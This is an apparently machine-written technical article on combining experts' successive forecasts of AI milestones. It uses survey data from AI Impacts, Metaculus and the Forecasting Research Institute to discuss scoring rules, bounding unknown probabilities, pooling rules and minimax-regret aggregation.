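# Combining successive expert forecasts of AI milestones without assuming a distribution

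## The problem and the three assumptions to be avoided

Forecast aggregation combines several people's probabilities for the same event into a single probability. Researchers in statistics, economics and computer science developed most of its theory with the weather, the economy or medical prognoses in mind. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to combine because the events may lie decades away, few of them have happened, and forecasters keep revising their answers.

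The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences about the future of their field since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the series, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of it was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wait until that year therefore fell from 45 years to 18. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years passed between the surveys and the other 19 are revision. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also gives 2047 for the 2,778 respondents of 2023, but puts the change since 2022 at 13 years,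 not the 12 that Portfolio's dates imply.

Revisions do not always make forecasts earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recounts that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away. In the year up to February 2026, the median then moved from 2031 to 2033.

Suppose someone needs one number from such a record, perhaps the chance that AI reaches a given capability by the end of 2030. She could use only the newest round, average all the rounds, or extend the trend to predict the next round. Each of these methods is an aggregator, a rule that combines several forecasts into one, and each depends on an assumption about why the forecasts changed.

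A milestone is an AI capability with written criteria for deciding whether and when AI has reached it. Several people forecast the milestone on several occasions, called rounds. The successive forecasts of one person or panel for the same event form a forecast stream. The aggregator has to combine all the streams into one probability, the aggregate, before the event resolves and anyone can check who was right.

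### An invented example

Two forecasters, A and B, give the probability that AI reaches a milestone by the end of 2030. The people, the milestone and the figures are invented.

| | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Forecaster B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Averaging the January 2026 forecasts gives 0.60, and averaging all six gives about 0.37. Extending A's trend doesn't work, because another increase of the same size would push A's forecast above 1. Both forecasters raised their forecasts every year, but their forecasts are much further apart at the end than at the start, and an aggregator has to account for that too.

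### Probabilities by a date

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when a milestone will arrive. A fuller forecast gives, for every date, the probability that the milestone arrives on or before that date. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a cumulative curve. The curve can never fall, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. It need not reach 1, because the milestone may never arrive.

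Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) collects curves of this sort. When 1,499 people had answered, the combined curve passed 25% in October 2026, 50% in April 2030 and 75% in April 2038, and put 1.7% on dates after 2199. People quote the median, but the quartiles are more than eleven years apart.

Surveys usually collect only one or two points on the curve, which leaves the rest of it open. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the milestone is an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

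In the invented example, experts give a probability for a fixed date, so each answer is the height of one curve at the end of 2030. This turns a question about time into a yes-or-no event, the kind that most aggregation theory deals with.

### Scores and calibration

Once an event resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, taken as a loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. The January 2026 forecasts would score as follows:

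| Forecast | Brier, if reached | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if reached | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| B: 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Average: 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.999 to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score just under 1, the worst possible score. Her logarithmic loss is about 6.9, and it would grow without limit as she approached certainty.

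Both rules are proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability of an event is b and reports p, her expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when p = b. Some plausible rules are not proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a weather forecaster p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 can then expect 0.52 from an honest report and 0.60 from claiming certainty, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

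A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which she gives probability p, a share p happen. This is a property of her whole record, so one event cannot test it. If AI reaches the milestone by 2030, that does not refute B's 0.30, because three in ten events given that probability should happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who gave every milestone the same probability, equal to the share that AI eventually reaches in time, would be calibrated but would not tell anyone which ones to expect. Even calibration is hard to check for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main gaps.

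### Why the two forecasts alone do not settle the answer

Experts A and B, who forecast 0.90 and 0.30, can both be calibrated and reason without error if they have seen different evidence. The right aggregate then depends on the information structure, which is the joint distribution of the outcome and what each expert has observed. It includes how strong each expert's evidence is and how much their evidence overlaps.

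Suppose A knows everything B knows, and more. B's forecast then adds nothing, and the right aggregate is 0.90. If B is the one who knows more, it is 0.30. Both are cases of nested information, which the technical papers call Blackwell-ordered. (The same idea fits one forecaster at two dates, provided she forgets nothing in between.)

Suppose instead that the two have conditionally independent signals, meaning that their evidence is unrelated once the outcome is fixed, and that both started from the same prior, the probability they held before seeing any evidence. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are A's odds times B's odds, divided by the prior odds. A's odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9 and B's are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43, so their product is about 3.86. If the prior is 0.5, its odds are 1 and the aggregate is 0.79. If the prior is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, so the combined odds are about 15.4 and the aggregate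 is 0.94. The aggregate should be higher than either forecast here, because each forecaster has separate evidence that moved her up from 0.2.

So the same pair of numbers can support 0.30, 0.79, 0.90 or 0.94, depending on facts not included in the pair. The average, 0.60, matches none of these, but it may still be a sensible hedge for someone who can't tell which case applies.

### Three assumptions

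"Without distributional assumptions" can refer to at least three different assumptions, and a method can avoid one while relying heavily on the others.

One assumption to avoid is a parametric shape for each person's curve. Analysts who have only two or three points per person often fit a standard family of curves through them and read the remaining dates off the fit. Sandkühler and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If we treat that pair as one person's answer and count from 2023, a lognormal curve through the two points gives 35% by 2037, and a Weibull curve gives 33%. But the Weibull curve reaches 90% around 2098, and the lognormal around 2167. Nothing the respondents said favours one date over the other. Without an assumed shape, the two points imply only that the probability by 2037 is between 10% and 50%. Methods that combine stated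 probabilities for fixed dates drop this assumption, but they provide little information about dates on which nobody was asked.

Another assumption is a model of how the experts' information is related. Neyman describes Bayesian aggregation as making such a model and deducing the correct posterior within it; the calculation above with conditionally independent signals is a simple example. For AI forecasts, the model is mostly guesswork. During the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, the evaluation group METR updated the benchmark that the eight-hour question refers to, adding a new AI model on 8 May. Respondents who answered early and late may well have had different evidence, and a published median gives no way to separate them. Minimax-regret rules avoid the need for such a model by using an aggregator whose worst case is tolerable across a whole class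 of information structures.

Methods that do not assume a particular distribution still make other assumptions. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) assumes that some information structure exists, though the aggregator does not know its details, and that the experts share a prior and apply Bayes' rule to what they observe. This fits AI awkwardly. Two such experts with identical evidence would have to give identical probabilities, whereas Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of that disagreement presumably comes from evidence these people do not share. If much of it comes from different priors, theorems that assume a common prior apply to AI milestones only by analogy.

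Finally, a method may assume that a fixed random process generates the outcomes. An analyst who uses past milestones to estimate how often A's forecasts of 0.90 come true, and applies the result to the next milestone, assumes that the same process generates them all. A change in how laboratories build AI systems, or in which milestones people choose to ask about, would undermine that assumption. Online learning from expert advice doesn't need it. The aggregator adjusts each expert's weight as questions resolve, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose to make it perform badly. This approach also doesn't require an information structure, but it does require resolved questions, which are missing for a milestone with no track record.

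### Two meanings of regret

Both of these last approaches promise low regret, but they measure it against different rivals.

Arieli and colleagues compare the aggregator with an all-knowing forecaster who has seen every expert's evidence and knows the information structure. Regret is the aggregator's expected loss on a single event minus this forecaster's expected loss, in the worst case over the class of structures considered. With the Brier score, this difference in expected loss equals the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the all-knowing forecaster's probability. In the example, where the average is 0.60, the all-knowing forecaster's probability is 0.90 if A knows everything B knows, and 0.30 if B knows everything A knows. In either case, the average's expected loss is higher by 0.30² = 0.09. That figure applies to one pair of forecasts. The regret of averaging as a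 rule is the expected difference over all the pairs a structure can produce, calculated for the worst structure. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that any aggregator can guarantee.

In online learning, the aggregator is compared with the best single expert in hindsight over a series of resolved questions. Suppose ten milestones have resolved, and the Brier scores total 1.9 for the aggregator, 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B (invented figures again). The aggregator's cumulative regret is 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3. The best expert is much easier to match than the all-knowing forecaster, whom nobody can beat in expectation. An aggregator that pools evidence well can beat every individual expert, which makes its cumulative regret negative. However, an aggregator with hardly any cumulative regret may still forecast badly if all the experts do.

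The two meanings also call for different data. Arieli and colleagues study a single encounter in which the aggregator has no experience of the experts, such as a patient collecting prognoses from several physicians. A first forecast of a new AI milestone looks similar, although their aggregator sees only one forecast from each expert rather than several rounds. Cumulative regret needs a history of outcomes, which extra rounds of forecasting don't provide. A and B have made six forecasts between them, but all six will be scored against the same outcome, which may not be known until the end of 2030.

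## Putting one round of forecasts into a common form

A and B each gave a probability for the same milestone and date, but real AI forecasters seldom answer in the same form. Some name a year for a given probability, others give a probability for a given year or estimate a quantity, and they use different definitions. Before pooling the forecasts, an analyst has to convert each one into the probability that one milestone arrives by one date, preferably without adding beliefs that no forecaster expressed.

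### What the main sources collect

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they thought high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The original analysts fitted a gamma curve, from a two-parameter family often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers, and averaged the heights of the curves year by year. That average passes 50% in 2047, the headline year.

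*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions ask what a quantity will be on a fixed date, and respondents often give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute usually reports the median of respondents' 50th percentiles.

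A forecast of AI performance on a fixed date is easy to convert into a limit on the probability of reaching a milestone by that date. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. If the milestone is completing four-hour tasks at that rate by then, the median expert's probability is at most 0.5.

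Other LEAP answers are hard to convert. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The institute later corrected the wording, because the experts had forecast how the panel would describe the world in 2030. The average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. An expert could be almost certain that only 23% will choose it, so the number is not the probability of an event and should not be pooled with probabilities.

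Metaculus collects whole curves, which leave no dates to fill in. At the other extreme, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a separate median for each of its authors and does not pool them. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. For the end of 2028, that turns "at most 0.5" into "at least 0.5", and the two medians support nothing more precise. (They are also out of date, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a newer update from November 2026.)

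### Three answers do not make a curve

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of these points but usually not all three. If we count years from 2026, the gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% in 2060, ten years before she does, and gives about 96% by 2070. The curve through the last two points gives about 17% by 2030 instead of her 10%. The two curves give 31% and 35% for 2035, a year she never mentioned.

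The survey analysts compromised by choosing the curve with the smallest squared differences in probability. Adamczewski found that this curve often matched two answers but not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The error in probability is about 0.1, the same as confusing 0.5 with 0.6. But the curve reduced her chance that the milestone would take longer than 150 years from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

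He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers, the aggregate hardly changed. This may be because most of the fits were acceptable, though he writes that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. With thousands of respondents, the errors may also largely cancel, but an analyst with a panel of twelve couldn't rely on that. Even a flexible curve has a shape between the points that the expert did not specify.

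The alternative relies only on the fact that a cumulative curve never falls. For a date t, let L be the highest probability the expert gave for any date up to t, and U the lowest she gave for any date from t onwards. If she gave none up to t, L is 0, and if she gave none from t onwards, U is 1. Her probability for t must lie between L and U. For the expert above, the probability for 2035 is between 0.10 and 0.50. Her answers don't narrow that range further, because her curve could stay at 0.10 until 2039 or jump to 0.50 in 2031.

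The same reasoning applies to published opinions. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His probability is therefore between 0.25 and 0.50 by 2030, and between 0.50 and 0.75 by 2040.

Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives bounds on the average:

(1/n) Σ Lᵢ ≤ (1/n) Σ pᵢ ≤ (1/n) Σ Uᵢ

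Here pᵢ is expert i's unknown probability for the date, and n is the number of experts. An invented panel of three, with 2035 as the target, might look like this:

| Answers given | Lower bound for 2035 | Upper bound for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2070 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20% by 2034, 40% by 2044 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% by 2035 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The third expert's forecast was for the target year, so her lower and upper bounds are equal. The easiest way to narrow the range is to ask about that year in the next round.

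Bounds also help when comparing rounds of the AI Impacts series, because respondents in each round are asked about the same numbers of years ahead, and therefore about different calendar years. Nobody in 2023 gave a probability for 2040. According to Adamczewski, the respondents who gave probabilities averaged 18.3% for ten years ahead (2033) and 34.7% for twenty (2043), so their average for 2040 must lie between about 18% and 35%. This interval is wide, but it holds whatever shape their curves have.

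### Answers of "never"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. For each probability level (10%, 50% and 90%), respondents could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never". Of 170 responses, 2 were "never" at 10%, 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

An expert who answers "never" at the 90% mark may well expect the milestone, since the answer means only that her probability stays below 0.9 however long one waits. Dropping such answers makes the group look more confident than it is. If we rank the 28 "never" answers after every dated one, the median falls at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so the true median for the 90% mark is probably later than the published 2075. The correction would be slight at the 50% mark.

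Leaving out people who answer "never" can noticeably change the percentages. Müller and Bostrom report a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, in which 123 people said when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty of them said never. The 23 who chose a period within 50 years make up 19% of everyone who answered, but 32% of those who named a period.

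*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) used open-ended questions and counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and the analysis excluded those answers too. They were hard to include because every gamma curve eventually rises to 1. Bounds can represent "never" directly. If the expert in the example had said "never" instead of 2070 at the 90% mark, her probability for 2100 would lie between 0.50 and 0.90.

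### Framing and definitions

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the sample named years and half gave probabilities in answer to what should have been the same question. The median wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years among those who named years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, so the form of the question doubled the wait. Adamczewski found the effect in narrower milestones too. For AI that can replace retail salespeople, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was 50% by 2043, but about 85% of the people who named years put the 50% mark before 2043.

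A change of wording has a still larger effect. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As Grace and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Respondents nevertheless put full automation much later:

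| Round | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may not explain all of it, since respondents consider a series of particular occupations before they reach the question about full automation, and only the task question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

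Adamczewski pools the two versions with equal weight because he worries that readers will otherwise pick the version they like. He has some evidence for this, since six of the seven articles he found that cited either result gave only the one for tasks. Equal weighting is reasonable for a single headline figure, but for a sequence of rounds it matters more that the mix of versions stays the same. If one round had more respondents naming years than the last, the aggregate would move earlier even if nobody had learned anything. An analyst can avoid this by treating each version as a separate stream and pooling the streams with fixed weights.

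Definitions also differ between surveys, sometimes under the same name. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts' version. Forecasts of the two shouldn't be averaged, because the result wouldn't be a forecast of either milestone. But a forecast of one can still set a bound on the other. If reaching milestone X entails having reached milestone Y, a coherent forecaster can't give X a higher probability than Y for the same date. Someone who gives AI Impacts' version 30% by 2040 must therefore give Müller and Bostrom's at least 30%, and her answer can enter a pool for the easier milestone as the interval from 0.30 to 1.

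The assumption that science continues without major disruption also requires a bound. Let q be an expert's probability that no major disruption occurs, and let c be her probability of the milestone given no such disruption. Her unconditional probability is qc plus something between 0 and 1 − q, depending on what she expects after a disruption. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.5, her unconditional probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. AI Impacts doesn't ask for q, so its forecasts remain conditional unless the analyst supplies a value.

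These differences also determine which rounds belong in one sequence. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions in that round were identical to those of 2016, whereas Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of them in a 2019 follow-up survey. It is therefore hard to say how much of any change between the 2019 answers and those of the other two rounds comes from the wording.

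### Changes in who answers

LEAP is designed to survey the same panel repeatedly, so it can show how individual experts revise their forecasts. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The 2022 round surveyed authors from two conferences. AI Impacts expanded this to six publication venues in 2023, the same round in which the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence fell furthest.

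The mean forecast can change between rounds because the mix of respondents changed, even if nobody revised their forecast. Suppose one group of researchers gives a milestone a probability of 0.30 in both rounds and another gives it 0.60 in both. If the second group grows from a fifth of the sample to half, the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

Groups of AI researchers do differ this much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that which conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at a meeting devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and with less uncertainty. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups. The overall median was 2040 because the first group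 supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Müller and Bostrom counted the answers of people who belonged to several groups once for each group.

The simplest remedy is to compare only groups that appear in every round, such as authors from the two conferences that every round has covered. Another is to average within each group first and then combine the groups with weights that stay fixed from round to round. Neither remedy corrects for people who never reply. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations in the December 2024 round brought a response. It adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Dropping out partway is a much smaller problem, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of people who began the 2023 survey reached its last question.

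### Why medians do not multiply

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's median year was 2050. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.50 gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but this need not equal the median of the probabilities found by doing the same calculation for each expert.

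For a single expert, the multiplication is correct. Her probability by 2050 is her probability before 2100 times her probability by 2050 given that it happens before 2100. But the two published medians may belong to different people, as with these three invented experts:

| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Second expert | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
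| Third expert | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The first two columns have the published medians, but the median probability by 2050 is 0.08, whereas multiplying the published medians gives 0.40. In general, those two medians allow a median probability by 2050 anywhere from about 0 to 0.50. It cannot exceed 0.50 because no expert's probability by 2050 can exceed her conditional one. It can be close to 0 because nearly half the panel might doubt that AGI will arrive this century, while a different group of nearly half thinks it will arrive but only after 2050. Getting the right number requires multiplying each expert's own two probabilities and then taking the median of the products.

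The medians of experts' scenario probabilities may not sum to 1 either. If three experts assign slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each scenario is 0.3, and the three medians sum to 0.9. Murphy and colleagues use averages for their scenario questions for this reason, although they report medians elsewhere.

### Rules for pooling

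Once every expert has a probability pᵢ for the same milestone and date, the simplest aggregate is the mean, (1/n) Σ pᵢ. Its Brier score equals the experts' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts, whatever the outcome and without any assumption about the experts. If A forecasts 0.90, B forecasts 0.30, and AI reaches the milestone, their average score is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, the variance is 0.09, and the mean of 0.60 scores 0.16. The mean therefore always scores at least as well as the experts do on average, though not necessarily as well as the best expert.

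Log-odds pooling converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts back:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A's odds are 9 and B's are 0.43, so the geometric mean is about 1.96 and the pooled probability is 0.66. The matching guarantee is that the pool's logarithmic score is never worse than the experts' average score. The pool is also consistent with Bayes' rule. If all the experts see the same new evidence and agree on how strong it is, each one's log-odds shift by the same amount, and so do the pool's. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, A moves to 0.947 and B to 0.462, and their log-odds pool rises to 0.80, the same result as updating the old pool directly. By contrast, the mean of the new probabilities is 0.70, while updating the old mean of 0.60 gives 0.75.

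The two rules differ most when somebody is nearly certain. The last two rows below are Adamczewski's examples.

| Forecasts | Mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 60% | 66% |
| 99.9% and 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

Between the last two rows, one expert lowers her forecast by a factor of ten. The mean barely changes, while the log-odds pool falls by two thirds. Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on what she knows. The log-odds pool of 99.9% and 50% is 97%, which is sensible if the 99.9% reflects strong evidence and the 50% only means "no idea". But if the 99.9% is overconfident, the pool gives far too much weight to the less careful forecaster. A single forecast of 0 or 1 determines the pool regardless of the other forecasts, and the pool is undefined if experts forecast both.

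The median takes the middle forecast, so a single answer has little influence, whether it is reckless or well informed. It is also convenient for AI timelines because, as Adamczewski observes, taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. He suspects this is a theorem but has not proved it.

Averaging dates, such as everyone's 50% year, preserves the shape of individual forecasts. If two experts have the same steep curve twenty years apart, averaging their dates gives an equally steep curve halfway between, whereas averaging their probabilities gives a curve with a long flat stretch in the middle. But dates have no upper limit, so a few very late ones can dominate the mean. In 2023, among the people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 1,310 years, and the median was 20.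 For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years, presumably because a few people typed enormous numbers to mean "never".

All four rules produce a result between the lowest and highest forecasts. The result can fall outside that range only if the analyst also extremizes it, which means moving it away from a baseline because the experts hold partly different evidence.

### How much the choice changes AI forecasts

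The respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 allow a comparison of the mean and the median with no curve fitting at all. These are Adamczewski's figures, rounded:

| Milestone and years ahead | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| Every task, 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| Every task, 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| Every occupation, 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Every occupation, 20 years | 12% | 2% |
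| Every occupation, 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The mean is higher than the median throughout, and for occupations the gap is proportionally large. Most respondents gave full automation almost no chance within 20 years, but a minority gave it a substantial chance. In the fitted curves, the mean eventually falls below the median. At late dates most people are nearly certain of automation, but a minority of doubters lowers the mean, which for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

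Adamczewski could not apply log-odds pooling directly to the fitted curves, because at almost every date some of them were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. When he raised values below 10% to 10% and lowered values above 90% to 90% before pooling, the result was close to the ordinary mean. With limits closer to 0 and 1, it was further from the mean. The result therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

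Other data sets show smaller differences. Atkinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted gamma curves to another set of AGI forecasts and pooled them by log-odds. He got 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which he described as pretty similar to the original aggregate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared ways of handling dates in forecasts of when AI systems could collectively do 90% of human tasks. The median forecast of the wait until a 50% chance was 25 years, and the median of the fitted curves also gave about 25, but the mean forecast was 65.

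None of this shows which rule is most accurate, since the milestones have not resolved. Adamczewski chose the median for his own summary and rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". The mean has a practical advantage here because it remains informative when experts give forecasts of 0 or 1, answer "never", or give intervals instead of exact probabilities. Log-odds pooling does not, because one expert's lower bound of 0 makes the pool's lower bound 0. When every expert has given a probability for the target date and none is close to 0 or 1, both the mean and the log-odds pool are worth calculating. A large difference between them means that the aggregate depends on how much to trust the most confident expert.

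## Minimax-regret rules for a milestone with no track record

If A forecasts 0.90 and B forecasts 0.30, the mean is 0.60 and the log-odds pool is 0.66. Which is better depends on how far to trust the more confident forecaster, and an analyst with no resolved milestones has no record to check. Minimax-regret rules are meant for this situation. The analyst decides which information structures are possible, works out how badly each rule does under the worst of them, and picks the rule whose worst case is least bad.

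### A game against an adversary

Arieli and colleagues set the problem up as a game. The aggregator commits to a rule f, which turns any pair of forecasts x₁ and x₂ into an aggregate f(x₁, x₂). An adversary who knows the rule then chooses an information structure from an agreed class. The outcome and the experts' evidence are drawn at random from that structure, each expert reports the correct probability given her own evidence, and the aggregator applies the rule. The aggregator's loss is her regret against the all-knowing forecaster.

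Regret has a simple form. Suppose that, given all the experts' evidence, the probability of the milestone is q, and the aggregate is a. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the aggregate's expected score is (a − q)² + q(1 − q). The all-knowing forecaster reports q, so her expected score is just q(1 − q), and the difference is (a − q)². Averaging over everything the experts might have observed gives

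regret = E[(f(x₁, x₂) − q)²],

the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the all-knowing forecast. The square root of the regret is therefore an error in units of probability. A regret of 0.0225 means a root-mean-square error of 0.15, and a regret of 0.0625 means 0.25. These are averages over the evidence that might have turned up, so a particular aggregate can be much further off.

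One way to prove a lower bound on the loss of every rule is to have the adversary choose at random among several structures and tell the aggregator the odds. If even an aggregator that knows the odds must lose a certain amount on average, then every rule must lose at least that much under at least one of the structures.

### No assumption about the evidence

If the adversary may choose any information structure, the aggregator can do nothing useful. In an invented example, AI will reach a milestone on time only if the chips a laboratory has bought match the software it plans to run. The chips and the software each follow one of two standards, and all four combinations are equally likely. One expert knows which chips the laboratory bought, and the other knows which software it will use.

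| | Software for standard 1 | Software for standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of standard 1 | reached (probability 1/4) | not reached (1/4) |
| Chips of standard 2 | not reached (1/4) | reached (1/4) |

Each expert knows only her own half, so she says 0.5. Someone with both halves knows the answer, so q is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the rule returns a for the pair (0.5, 0.5), its expected squared distance from q is a²/2 + (1 − a)²/2, which is at least 1/4. A rule that always returns 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from q, so its regret is at most 1/4, which is therefore the best possible guarantee.

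Neyman uses the same structure to show that agreement is no sign of accuracy, since the two experts agree from the start and are as far from the truth as they could be. Arieli and colleagues alter the example so that the forecasts vary slightly around 0.5, and anyone who knows the information structure can work out the answer from them. The comparison could otherwise seem unfair, because nobody could extract the answer from two forecasts of 0.5. The best guarantee in the altered example is still 1/4, even against a rival who sees only the forecasts.

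Any better guarantee has to come from restricting the adversary.

### One expert knows more, but nobody knows which

Suppose the experts' information is nested, but the analyst can't tell which expert knows more. If she could, she would adopt that expert's forecast and have no regret. A later section covers one person's successive forecasts, the usual case in which the order is known.

The mean of the two forecasts does poorly. In its worst case, one expert knows only the prior of 0.5 and the other already knows the outcome. The forecasts are then 0.5 and either 0 or 1, so the mean is always 0.25 from the right answer and its regret is 0.25², or 0.0625.

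Following whichever forecast is further from 0.5, on the theory that confidence reflects evidence, can be worse still. Suppose the less informed expert says 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. When she says 0.2, the better informed expert says 0 with probability 5/7 and 0.7 with probability 2/7. The case where she says 0.8 is the mirror image. When the forecasts are 0.2 and 0.7, the analyst adopts 0.2, because it is further from 0.5, and misses the better informed forecast by 0.5. This or its mirror image happens two times in seven, so the regret is at least 2/7 × 0.5², or about 0.071.

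The best rule lies between the mean and the more extreme forecast. To find the limit on how well any rule can do, Arieli and colleagues let the adversary toss a coin to decide which expert is better informed. The less informed expert says x or 1 − x with equal probability, where x is below 0.5. If she says x, the better informed expert says either 0 or 1 − x. If she says 1 − x, the better informed expert says either 1 or x. An analyst who sees the pair x and 1 − x cannot tell which expert is better informed. Her best answer is 0.5, which is 0.5 − x away from the right one.

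This pair turns up with probability x/(1 − x), since the better informed expert's forecasts have to average x when the other expert says x. Any rule therefore loses at least

(x/(1 − x)) · (1/2 − x)².

The adversary's best choice is x = (3 − √5)/4, about 0.19, which gives a loss of (5√5 − 11)/8, about 0.0225. In this worst case, a good rule is exactly right about 76% of the time and misses by 0.31 the rest of the time, so its root-mean-square error is 0.15.

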